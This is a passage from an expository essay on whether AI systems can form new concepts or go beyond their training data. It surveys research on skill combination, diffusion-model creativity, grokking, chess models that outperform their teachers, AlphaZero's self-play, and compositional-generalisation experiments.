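- **Combinational** creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system.
- **Exploratory** creativity finds new possibilities within an established style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. A street artist might discover that her usual way of sketching can also capture the hint of a smile.
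- **Transformational** creativity changes the style itself, so that people can think things that the old rules excluded. In the nineteenth century, chemists thought of carbon atoms as linking up in strings, until August Kekulé proposed that those in benzene form a ring.

In these terms, Schneier and Rafi credit AI with combination and exploration but not, so far, with transformation. Boden herself thought combination was harder for computers than transformation. A computer can easily pair ideas at random, but choosing worthwhile pairs takes a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and many ways of linking the items in it. She told anyone waiting for a computer to make a subtle joke by combining ideas, "don't hold your breath". As for transformation, programs that randomly changed their own rules had already produced startling images, though people did the selecting because it was hard to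 state what makes an image good.

Language models have the store of knowledge that Boden thought computers lacked, and they are now good at combining ideas. Her point about selection still holds, because a computer can break the rules of a field in a million ways, nearly all of them worthless. The claim that AI does not form new concepts is therefore more plausible if it means that AI lacks the judgement to tell which changes to the rules are worth making. That may be why the claim seems plausible even in mathematics, where a program can check whether a proof is correct more easily than whether a definition is worth having.

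### More combinations than sentences

A system that only recombines ideas can still do a great deal. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) treats understanding a passage as using several skills at once. In one example, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To understand the sentence, a reader has to resolve the pronoun, follow the causal link, and know something about councillors and demonstrations.

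The number of possible sets of skills grows much faster than the number of skills. With 1,000 skills, the number of different sets of five is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 8,250,291,250,200

or a little over eight trillion. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, estimate that RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, has at most 50 billion sentences. That makes 165 sets for every sentence. Even the 13 trillion tokens that Felin and Holweg assumed for the models of early 2024 would be only about 650 billion sentences, at 20 tokens each, or roughly one for every 13 sets. Arora and Goyal conclude that a model competent at even a tenth of the possible sets must have learned to handle combinations it never saw.

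This count alone is less decisive than it looks, because one passage can use more than five skills. A passage that uses ten contains 252 sets of five, so 50 billion such passages would contain 12.6 trillion sets, counting repeats. In practice, common skills would often appear together and many sets of rare skills would never appear, but we can't estimate how many sets are missing without knowing how often each skill occurs.

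Arora and Goyal also give a reason to expect models to learn combinations of skills. The avoidable part of a model's prediction error roughly halves when the model and its training data both grow tenfold. They assume that this error shows up as misunderstood passages and that each passage uses a random set of skills. Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages, and that this rate is low enough to guarantee a certain competence at most individual skills. After tenfold growth, it misunderstands 5%. If the passages are then paired at random, at most 10% of the pairs contain a misunderstood passage. This matches the original failure rate for single passages, so the guarantee for single skills now applies to pairs of skills. Another tenfold growth extends it to sets of four.

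The argument assumes the fall in error, so it doesn't explain how a network combines skills. It also applies only to text from the same source as the training data.

Yu and colleagues tested directly whether models can combine skills. They listed 101 skills that Wikipedia covers, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. For each question, they picked a topic and several skills at random and asked a model to write a few sentences on the topic that showed every skill. One question asked for three sentences about duelling with a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote as a duellist who called the fight a "dance with steel" and said victory was as certain as an object's fall. The duellist claimed to be nimble, like most renowned duellists, and said that only uneven ground could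 explain a defeat. GPT-4 used four sentences, but corrected this when asked to check its answer. The researchers tried some four-skill questions themselves and took over seven minutes per question on average.

The strictest version of the test left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for any skill the answer named. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of the five-skill questions and 8% of the six-skill ones. Meta's largest Llama 2 model already scored zero on the three-skill questions.

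To find out how many of GPT-4's successes could have been copies, Yu and colleagues estimated from RedPajama that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If these occur independently, the expected number of places in the corpus with five given skills and a given topic is at most

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

so no more than about 7% of the combinations appear there at all. Even if GPT-4 succeeded on every one of those, that leaves 5 of its 12 percentage points, or over a third of its successes, as new combinations. With six skills the 7% shrinks to 0.1%, and nearly all of its successes must be new.

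The test's main weakness is that it uses RedPajama as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which are secret. If GPT-4 learned from ten times as much text with the same mix of skills, the 7% would become about 70%, and the five-skill result would no longer be evidence of new combinations. The six-skill result would still hold, because 0.1% would become only 1%, well below 8%. Yu and colleagues also checked independence only for pairs of skills, and GPT-4 graded its own answers, with spot checks by people. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the test is good evidence that a model in 2023 could write combinations of skills it had never read. It is not evidence that the model could form new concepts, since every skill on the list appeared in Wikipedia.

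### How an image model makes a new picture

Researchers can trace recombination in much finer detail in image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to its training pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with a puzzle about what would happen if a model learned this task perfectly. Given a noisy picture x, it would work out how likely each training picture is to be the original underneath. Its weight for training picture xᵢ would be proportional to

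exp(−‖x − a·xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a²))

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the original remains at that stage, and ‖x − a·xᵢ‖ is the distance between the noisy picture and a faded copy of the training picture. The model would then move x towards the weighted average of the training pictures. That brings x nearer to the closest one, which raises that picture's weight, which pulls x nearer still. The process ends with an exact copy of a training picture. A model that was perfect at its training task could therefore never draw anything new.

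Real diffusion models do draw new things, so they must fall short of perfection in some useful way. Kamb and Ganguli trace this to two features of convolutional networks, a common design for handling images. One is locality, which means that the network decides how to change each pixel by looking only at a patch around it. The other is shift symmetry, which means that the network applies the same rule everywhere, whatever a patch's position in the picture. They worked out the best possible noise remover under each restriction:

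| Restriction | What the model can produce |
| --- | --- |
| None | Exact copies of training pictures |
| Shift symmetry only | Training pictures moved sideways, up or down |
| Locality only | Mixtures of patches from different training pictures, each in its original position |
| Both | Mixtures of patches from any training picture, in any position |

They also proved that, if the process settles, every pixel of the finished picture exactly matches the middle pixel of the training patch most similar to that pixel's surroundings. The result is a mosaic whose neighbouring pieces fit together.

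Their simplest example uses two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The restricted model can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the block around it. This allows stripes two pixels wide, where six of the nine pixels in each block match the middle one, but not stripes one pixel wide, where only three match. The number of allowed patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture, but none contains grey.

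To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formulas and to trained networks. They first measured the patch size the networks used at each stage, which shrinks as the picture takes shape, and used the same sizes in the formulas. For handwritten digits, clothes, small photographs and faces, the median agreement between predicted and actual pictures was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The formulas also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the network turns one area into a leg without information about how many legs are elsewhere.

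These results count against Vallor's view that a model's surprises come from artificial randomness, because the perfect noise remover starts from the same random noise and produces only copies. The restrictions built into the network make new pictures possible, and the randomness determines which one appears.

The theory covers small convolutional networks and tiny images. Many diffusion models also use attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a network that uses attention, the median agreement fell to 0.77, while a formula that could only copy scored 0.48. The network often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic, and they leave a full explanation to future work. Language models rely on attention throughout, so the patch theory can't show that they also assemble their output from pieces of training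 data.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this definition. A high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by training it on more data. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

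François Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests, which give a system unfamiliar puzzles to solve from very little information. His judgement of AI has changed with the results. In January 2025, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Chollet wrote that a system that passes the first test has "non-zero fluid intelligence" and more than memorised skill. The Decoder reports that he credited the progress to test-time adaptation, in which a system modifies itself while working on a problem, rather than to larger models. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, argued that large-scale pretraining had stopped improving true generalisation. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, described the main development of 2025 as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to a single task using feedback.

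In March 2026 Chollet was harsher about current models, telling Fast Company Middle East that they were lost in the third test's simple video games, which come without instructions, because they were "reliant on memorization and retrieval" and each game was new to them. By September a new OpenAI model had scored 62.7% on that test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If the games are as new as Chollet said, memorisation can't account for that score. The score doesn't affect his definition of intelligence, under which intelligence also depends on how much experience the model needed to reach it.

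Learning a skill quickly is different from forming a new concept. Someone who learns an unfamiliar card game in five minutes shows intelligence in Chollet's sense but doesn't produce an idea that is new to the world. High scores on his tests are therefore evidence against the claim that AI systems only apply patterns from their training data, but they don't establish whether those systems can form new concepts.

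### What would make a concept new

One objection is that people recombine ideas too. *Precis of The creative mind* (Boden, 1994) discusses the mathematician Henri Poincaré's picture of ideas as hooked atoms that unconscious thought sets in motion until some catch on one another. Kekulé's benzene ring also had familiar parts, since chemists knew about carbon atoms and everyone knew about rings. If a new concept cannot contain any old parts, people may never have formed one.

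An example from algebra suggests a better criterion. Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians had a formula for solving cubic equations. For x³ = 15x + 4, it gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

This was meaningless at the time, because mathematicians recognised no number with a negative square. Yet the equation has an ordinary solution, x = 4, since 64 = 60 + 4. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli published rules for calculating with the roots of negative numbers. Under his rules the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4.

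Mathematicians already had square roots and negative numbers, and it took no special insight to combine them by writing the square root of a negative number. Bombelli's achievement was to change the rules about what one may calculate with, and to show that the change gave correct answers to problems about ordinary numbers. His idea later proved useful far beyond cubic equations. By contrast, someone who uses number theory to solve a problem in geometry may do something brilliant without changing the rules of either field. So we might call a concept new if the existing rules excluded it, and important if it helps with problems other than the one that prompted it.

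The line between exploring a conceptual space and transforming it is still not sharp. In a reply to Boden in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), the AI researcher Alan Bundy compares creativity to rugby. In Boden's terms, players explore when they look for new tactics within the rules, and the sport's governing board transforms when it changes the rules to keep the game safe and attractive. But the board has its own standards for what makes a good rule, so it is also exploring, one level up. Lecture notes from the University of Sussex's *Generative Creativity* likewise describe transformation as a search through a space of conceptual spaces. Bundy adds that when a program appears to transform its rules, a human programmer has usually done the hard part by building the upper level.

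That last point is weaker for language models. Nobody programs their upper level by hand, and their training data contain many accounts of people changing the rules of a field. A model could learn from these that it sometimes pays to drop an axiom, or to treat a forbidden expression as a legitimate object, and apply the same move somewhere new. It would be recombining old ideas about how to change rules, but the result could still be a new concept. So even strong evidence that a model works by recombination can't establish that it is unable to form new concepts.

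Schneier and Rafi avoid this problem by judging AI on what it has produced. But new ideas can take a long time to be accepted. Mathematicians took more than two centuries to fully accept Bombelli's numbers. A theory that an AI proposed this year might look like a curiosity for decades, so the lack of such theories among AI's recognized successes is only weak evidence that AI can't form them. A quicker test would check whether a model can form a concept already known to be valuable, such as relativity, when its training data stop before anyone had thought of it.

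## The case that AI goes beyond its data

People who think AI can go beyond its training data have three main arguments. The first is that learning to predict the data well can lead a model to learn a general procedure. The second is that a model trained on many people's work can outperform each of them. The third is that a system that acts and observes the results can create data that no person wrote. These arguments are largely independent, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

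### A network that learned to add

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where four hours after ten is two. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. They trained the network on about 3,800 of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, or 30%. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so its input didn't show that 50 is closer to 51 than to 7.

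In one experiment, a neural network soon memorised its training questions but still did badly on questions it had never seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network gets its answers. It treats numbers as rotations:

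1. It turns a into an angle, k × a/113 of a full turn, where k is a fixed whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It does the same with b.
2. It combines these using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, which gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).
4. It adds up the results for several values of k, and the answer with the highest total gets the highest probability.

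With k = 1, for example, 100/113 of a turn followed by 50/113 of a turn makes one full turn plus 37/113, which points in the same direction as 37/113 alone, so the rotation handles the wrapping. The cosine in the third step is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer, but with only one value of k, some wrong answers come very close. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network used the five values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

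To check this account, the researchers removed the parts of the network's output that belonged to those five values, and its performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else instead, its predictions improved slightly. So the network calculated the answers to thousands of questions it had not been trained on, although its training had rewarded it only for predicting answers.

The training questions alone didn't force the network to learn the rotation procedure, since memorising the answers also fitted them perfectly. The researchers had added weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller parameters, and the procedure needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers. Their measurements show the procedure forming between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, before predictions on new questions had improved. The network then lost the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some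 similar pressure, it never generalised. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats memorising and generalising as competing mechanisms inside one network. Good prediction therefore leads to a general procedure when something favours the procedure over memorising. A large amount of data can help, because there is more to memorise. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough examples, the network's performance on old and new questions improved together.

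The main objection is that such clean cases may be rare. This was a tiny network with one exact task, and understanding it still took a lot of work by hand. Results vary even within arithmetic. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same addition task. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), networks trained on a smaller share of the possible examples grok more slowly and with more difficulty, especially on harder formulas such as polynomials. Much of what people ask a chatbot, such as whether a joke is funny, has no known formula for a network to discover.

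A network can also look messy because researchers haven't yet found the right way to describe it. Researchers used to think that networks learned modular multiplication by a less orderly method than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the apparent disorder to the use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. Analysis with the right tool showed that the network uses discrete logarithms to convert multiplication into addition. On a clock with 7 hours, for instance, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1 and then repeat. To multiply 6 by 5, we add their positions in the list, 3 and 5, to get 8, then subtract 6 because the list repeats after six steps. The second number in the list is 2, which is correct because 30 is 2 more than a multiple of 7.

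*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same rotation method in a very different kind of model, an image generator that had learned to add numbers presented as pictures. But this is arithmetic again, and the evidence so far doesn't show how often language models learn general procedures for other tasks.

### Better than its teachers

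In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether an imitator can do better than the people it imitates. They trained models to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. The models were not given a view of the board, the rules or any information about which players were good. One model learned only from players rated 1000 or lower, and two others from players rated up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at various levels, and lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move.

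At a temperature close to zero, where a model nearly always chooses its most probable move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage scores about 95% of the points on average. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players.

The explanation is that a low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose a position offers one good move and one bad move, and each player independently finds the good one 60% of the time. If three players vote, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

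0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

With 101 players the majority is right about 98% of the time, although no single player does better than 60%.

A model that has learned from these players gives the good move a probability of 60%. At a temperature of 1, it plays that move 60% of the time, like any one of them. At a temperature near zero, it plays the move almost every time, as a majority vote among very many such players would. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can't outperform its best teacher at a temperature of 1 if it matches the teachers exactly and each teacher is equally likely to have supplied each example, because its average result is then the average of theirs.

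The actual games fit this account. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. That is what we'd expect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but blunder now and then, each in a different way. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that players share. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, the model will fall into it nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed to improve because the better players' moves were less varied, and the researchers found less variety in the positions they could compare.

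The best objection is that averaging removes errors without adding ideas. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. The model does more than count votes. Most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, so it has to estimate what players would do in positions none of them faced. But under the voting explanation, its best moves are still ones many of those players would have chosen.

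*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three other ways a model can outperform its teachers. The researchers trained a small language model on paragraphs about fictional people and places, written as if by simulated experts. In one version, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. About 20 of the 100 experts agree on the true answer to a question, while the other 80 are spread over many false ones, so the true answer can be the most common even when far fewer than half the experts hold it.

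A model can also do well when most people are wrong in the same way, if the people who know the subject write more about it. If 1,000 people share a mistaken belief about copyright and write one post each, while 20 lawyers write 100 correct posts each, the data contain twice as many correct posts as mistaken ones.

The most relevant case is a model that combines facts no single expert knew. One expert might know which town a person comes from, and another might know which country the town is in. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model that favours simple solutions will learn to join such facts if joining them is simpler than memorising every answer. Their experiments support this when the experts are varied enough.

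Combining facts in this way can amount to a discovery. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and white, often have unusually viscous blood. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found some benefit. Swanson added an idea without needing a new concept. The objection about averaging therefore applies to votes, but not to models that can connect what different people know.

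### Whether minimising loss rules out new ideas

In a public exchange in June 2026, one side made a more general form of the objection. They argued that minimising a model's loss, the average penalty for its predictions, rules out novelty because the model that most closely matches existing text has the lowest loss. The computer scientist François Fleuret replied that the model learns the probability distribution of text written by people who had new ideas.

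The loss argument holds for a perfect fit to a finite collection. If a passage begins in a way that nothing else in the training data does, the model can reach the lowest possible loss only by reciting the rest. Kamb and Ganguli found that a perfect image generator would likewise only copy its training images. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends their explanation to data in which each position takes one of a fixed set of values.

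But models that fit the data equally well can give different answers for every new case, as the curves through the six points did, so the loss argument can't rule out novelty. The addition network answered all its training questions correctly both when it had only memorized the answers and when it could calculate them.

Fleuret is right that developers want the model to approximate the source of the text, and that this source includes people who sometimes had new ideas. A perfect model of physicists would sometimes produce new physics. It is less clear whether real models come close to this, because new ideas are rare and failing to predict them barely raises a model's loss. If one token in a million depends on a new idea, and a model's loss on those tokens is 5 points higher than it could be, its average loss rises by only 0.000005 points, so training puts little pressure on the model to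 learn how people come up with such ideas. Many ideas also came from experiments and observations, and the text may record only the results.

Fleuret's reply is also in tension with the chess result. A new idea usually starts as a minority view. If one writer in a thousand holds it, a perfect model will produce it one time in a thousand at a temperature of 1, but only about one time in a million at a temperature of 0.5. Lowering the temperature therefore removes the new idea along with the blunders, because both are improbable. To keep the new idea and discard the blunders, a system needs some way to determine which ideas work.

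### Move 37

In board games, the rules determine who wins, so a program can learn from the results of its own games as well as from human examples. AlphaGo, a Go program from the company now called Google DeepMind, first learned to imitate human players and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Professional commentators thought its move 37 in the second game was a mistake. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win. Lee said the move convinced him that AlphaGo was creative.

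Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page puts the chance of anyone playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a European champion whom AlphaGo had already beaten, explains on Google Arts & Culture that this was AlphaGo's own estimate of how likely a human player was to choose the move. A perfect imitator of human players would therefore almost never have played it, especially at a low sampling temperature. But AlphaGo also had a second network that estimated who would win from a given position, and it searched ahead through possible continuations. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value by playing itself, and might have missed the move if those games had never explored others like it.

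Lee's move 78 in the fourth game also had a probability of 1 in 10,000, and it helped him win. Very improbable moves are therefore not peculiar to either machines or humans.

AlphaGo had started from human games, so a critic could still credit some of its play to them. AlphaZero removed that possibility. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules and a network with random parameters. For each position, the network produces a probability p for every legal move and a prediction v of the result. A search then explores the promising moves and produces improved probabilities, π. At the end of the game the rules give a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

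(z − v)² − Σ π log p

along with a small penalty on large parameters. The first term is large when the network misjudged who would win, and the second when it gave little probability to the moves that the search preferred. Since the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses. The network learns to guess what the search would choose, the next search starts from better guesses, and the cycle repeats.

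After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, then a leading program. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also discovered the twelve most popular human openings on its own, so some human chess knowledge can be discovered through enough play.

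Other parts of what AlphaZero learned were new to people. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes how researchers extracted patterns from AlphaZero's internal calculations and kept those that another AI could learn and that did not appear in human games. They then showed examples to four leading grandmasters, and all four did better on positions of this type than they had before. Four people are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the result suggests that AlphaZero did more than reproduce human chess, since even the best human players could learn something new from it.

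AlphaZero satisfies the dependence claim, because its play derives from its design and the recorded experience of its own games. But it refutes the narrower idea that a learning system can only extrapolate from the human past. It also had clear limits. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well, and people supplied both the rules and the definition of winning. In Boden's terms, AlphaZero explored a conceptual space but never changed it. Hassabis similarly thinks true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than finding a new strategy for it.

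### Experience outside games

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose extending this way of learning to the wider world. David Silver was a lead developer of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They agree with much of Vallor's complaint about imitation. They suggest that an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming and testing hypotheses. They think an AI that can't do this will become an echo chamber of what people already know.

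"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes overcoming the limits of human data by having AI systems learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years instead of single conversations. Silver and Sutton think such systems may also develop ways of reasoning that don't resemble human language. Their example from mathematics is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

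The reward matters most, because if human experts judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences, the system can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate. The commentators would have rated AlphaGo's Move 37 poorly. Silver and Sutton therefore want "grounded rewards", which come from the environment, such as a student's exam results or the measured strength of a new material.

The claim that systems trained on human data can't go beyond existing human knowledge is overstated, since a model that combines facts from two people already does so in a small way. The argument for systems that run experiments is stronger, because such systems can learn something that isn't in any text.

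However, it depends on a reliable way to check success, which many fields lack. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind never moved from games, which have one precisely defined reward, to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. They sketch a solution in which a separate network combines many measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal, and adjusts that reward when the user is dissatisfied. For someone who wants to get fitter, the network might use heart rate, sleep and steps walked.

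*Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain which observations should count, or which should take priority when two conflict. The fitness example has this problem. Beta blockers lower a person's resting heart rate without making them any fitter, so a system that learned from heart rate alone might recommend them, and the user could object only after noticing the mistake.

Slow feedback is a further difficulty. AlphaZero trained on about 2.9 billion positions, and the result of each game was available as soon as it ended. A new drug takes years to test, as Silver and Sutton point out, even if an AI designs it quickly. The effects of a school reform may take a generation to appear, and people may still disagree about whether it worked. In philosophy or literature, there is little besides human judgement to test an AI's work against, so the ceiling that Silver and Sutton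 say human raters put on an AI's performance would apply there too.

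## Do models learn the rule or the surface pattern?

The network that learned to add on a clock could answer questions that weren't in its training data. To find out when other models do the same, researchers invent a small task, train a model on some of the possible examples and test it on the rest. They write the training data themselves, so they know exactly what they left out.

### Learning to jump twice

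Someone who learns a new verb can immediately use it in sentences they have never heard. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested that claim in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) using SCAN, a miniature language whose commands translate into sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice and run" becomes JUMP JUMP RUN, because "twice" repeats the action before it, while "and" joins two sequences in order.

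Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then a standard choice for language. The networks translated almost all the test commands correctly when those commands were a random sample. They did very badly when the test commands needed longer action sequences than any in training, or when the training data contained "jump" only by itself, even though it showed other verbs in many combinations. Lake and Baroni concluded that the best networks still could not combine familiar parts systematically, and that this probably helped explain why networks needed so much training data.

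Later work qualified this result but did not overturn it. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reports that well-tuned networks generalise to some extent on SCAN, and that simpler ones do better. But in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), one type of network scored 100% on a random sample but averaged only 12.5% on the "jump" test. Convolutional networks did better, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), but their mistakes were unsystematic, whereas a network that had learned what "twice" means would get it right after every verb.

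Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, got much better results by changing the training. They trained a network on a stream of small tasks that required it to combine words, and they changed the words' meanings from task to task. The network couldn't rely on memorised meanings, so to do well it had to learn to combine whatever meanings the current task supplied. After this training, it combined words about as systematically as people do. So neural networks can have the ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn said they lacked, but the earlier training did little to reward it.

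### The mirage experiments

A chain of thought ought to make new combinations of steps easier, because the model can write down the result of one step before starting the next. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this on short strings of letters, mainly with two operations. The first, "rotate", moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second, "shift", moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In a typical problem, the model applies two operations in a row and writes the intermediate string before the answer.

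Two operations allow only four kinds of two-step problem. The researchers trained models on one or more of these kinds and tested them on a kind they had left out:

| Training problems | Test problem | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
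| Rotate–shift only | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, rotating APPLE twice should give APPLE again, since 13 + 13 = 26. The model correctly writes NCCYR after the first rotation, but then it shifts the letters and answers CCYRN, because in training a shift always came after an opening rotation.

In the last row, the model is supposed to shift first, but it rotates first, as in training. It still gets the right answer because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When the researchers introduced a third operation for which order does matter, the correct answers disappeared.

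Models trained on strings of four letters got nothing right on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters so that the result had four. Random changes to the tokens of a question also lowered their scores. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought works well on questions like those in the training data, and that what looks like reasoning can instead be the product of memorised or interpolated patterns.

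They support this with a theorem. Let Δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If the loss on one question can never exceed B, then with high probability

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

The theorem limits how badly a model can do, but it doesn't imply that the model will do badly. For a kind of problem that never occurs in training, Δ is 1, so the theorem allows a loss of 2B, which is more than the largest possible loss. A model that answered every new question perfectly, as the fitted quadratic did at x = 20, would also satisfy the theorem. The case for a mirage therefore depends on the experiments.

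In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke replied that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to tell us much about reasoning models. He also considers the task computation rather than reasoning, because it has one fixed procedure, while a reasoning model has to choose between approaches and can abandon one that isn't working. He points out that Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the models to people, who also reason badly outside the subjects they know.

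The objection about size has not held up well, as the experiments now cover models of up to 14 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on the letter task, Meta's Llama 3 8B solved 8.5% of the problems with new combinations, and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B solved 0.01%. Both models got every two-step problem of the familiar kind right and every one-step problem wrong. A model that had learned the operations separately could perform one alone, so these models seem to have learned each two-step problem as a single template. Whether the task counts as reasoning also matters less than Goedecke suggests, because models that learn surface patterns should fail at simple computation too.

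A bigger weakness is that the training data had so little variety. A model can fit all the two-step training data by memorising at most three templates, so nothing in the data favours learning the operations separately. Training on a wider range of string lengths improved the models' performance on new lengths. A model also learned the missing combination quickly when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues take this as more evidence that models depend on similar examples, but it also suggests that the models were close to learning the rule.

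### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also miss a rule that produced every example in its training data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated planets orbiting their suns under Newton's laws. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on ten million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. On solar systems it hadn't seen, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

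In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits very accurately, using their elliptical shape. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the model had taken a similar step, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the forces. They reasoned that how a model extrapolates from a little new information reveals what it has learned. They then used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's predictions.

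The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the masses, relative velocities and relative positions directly, the same search recovered Newton's law.

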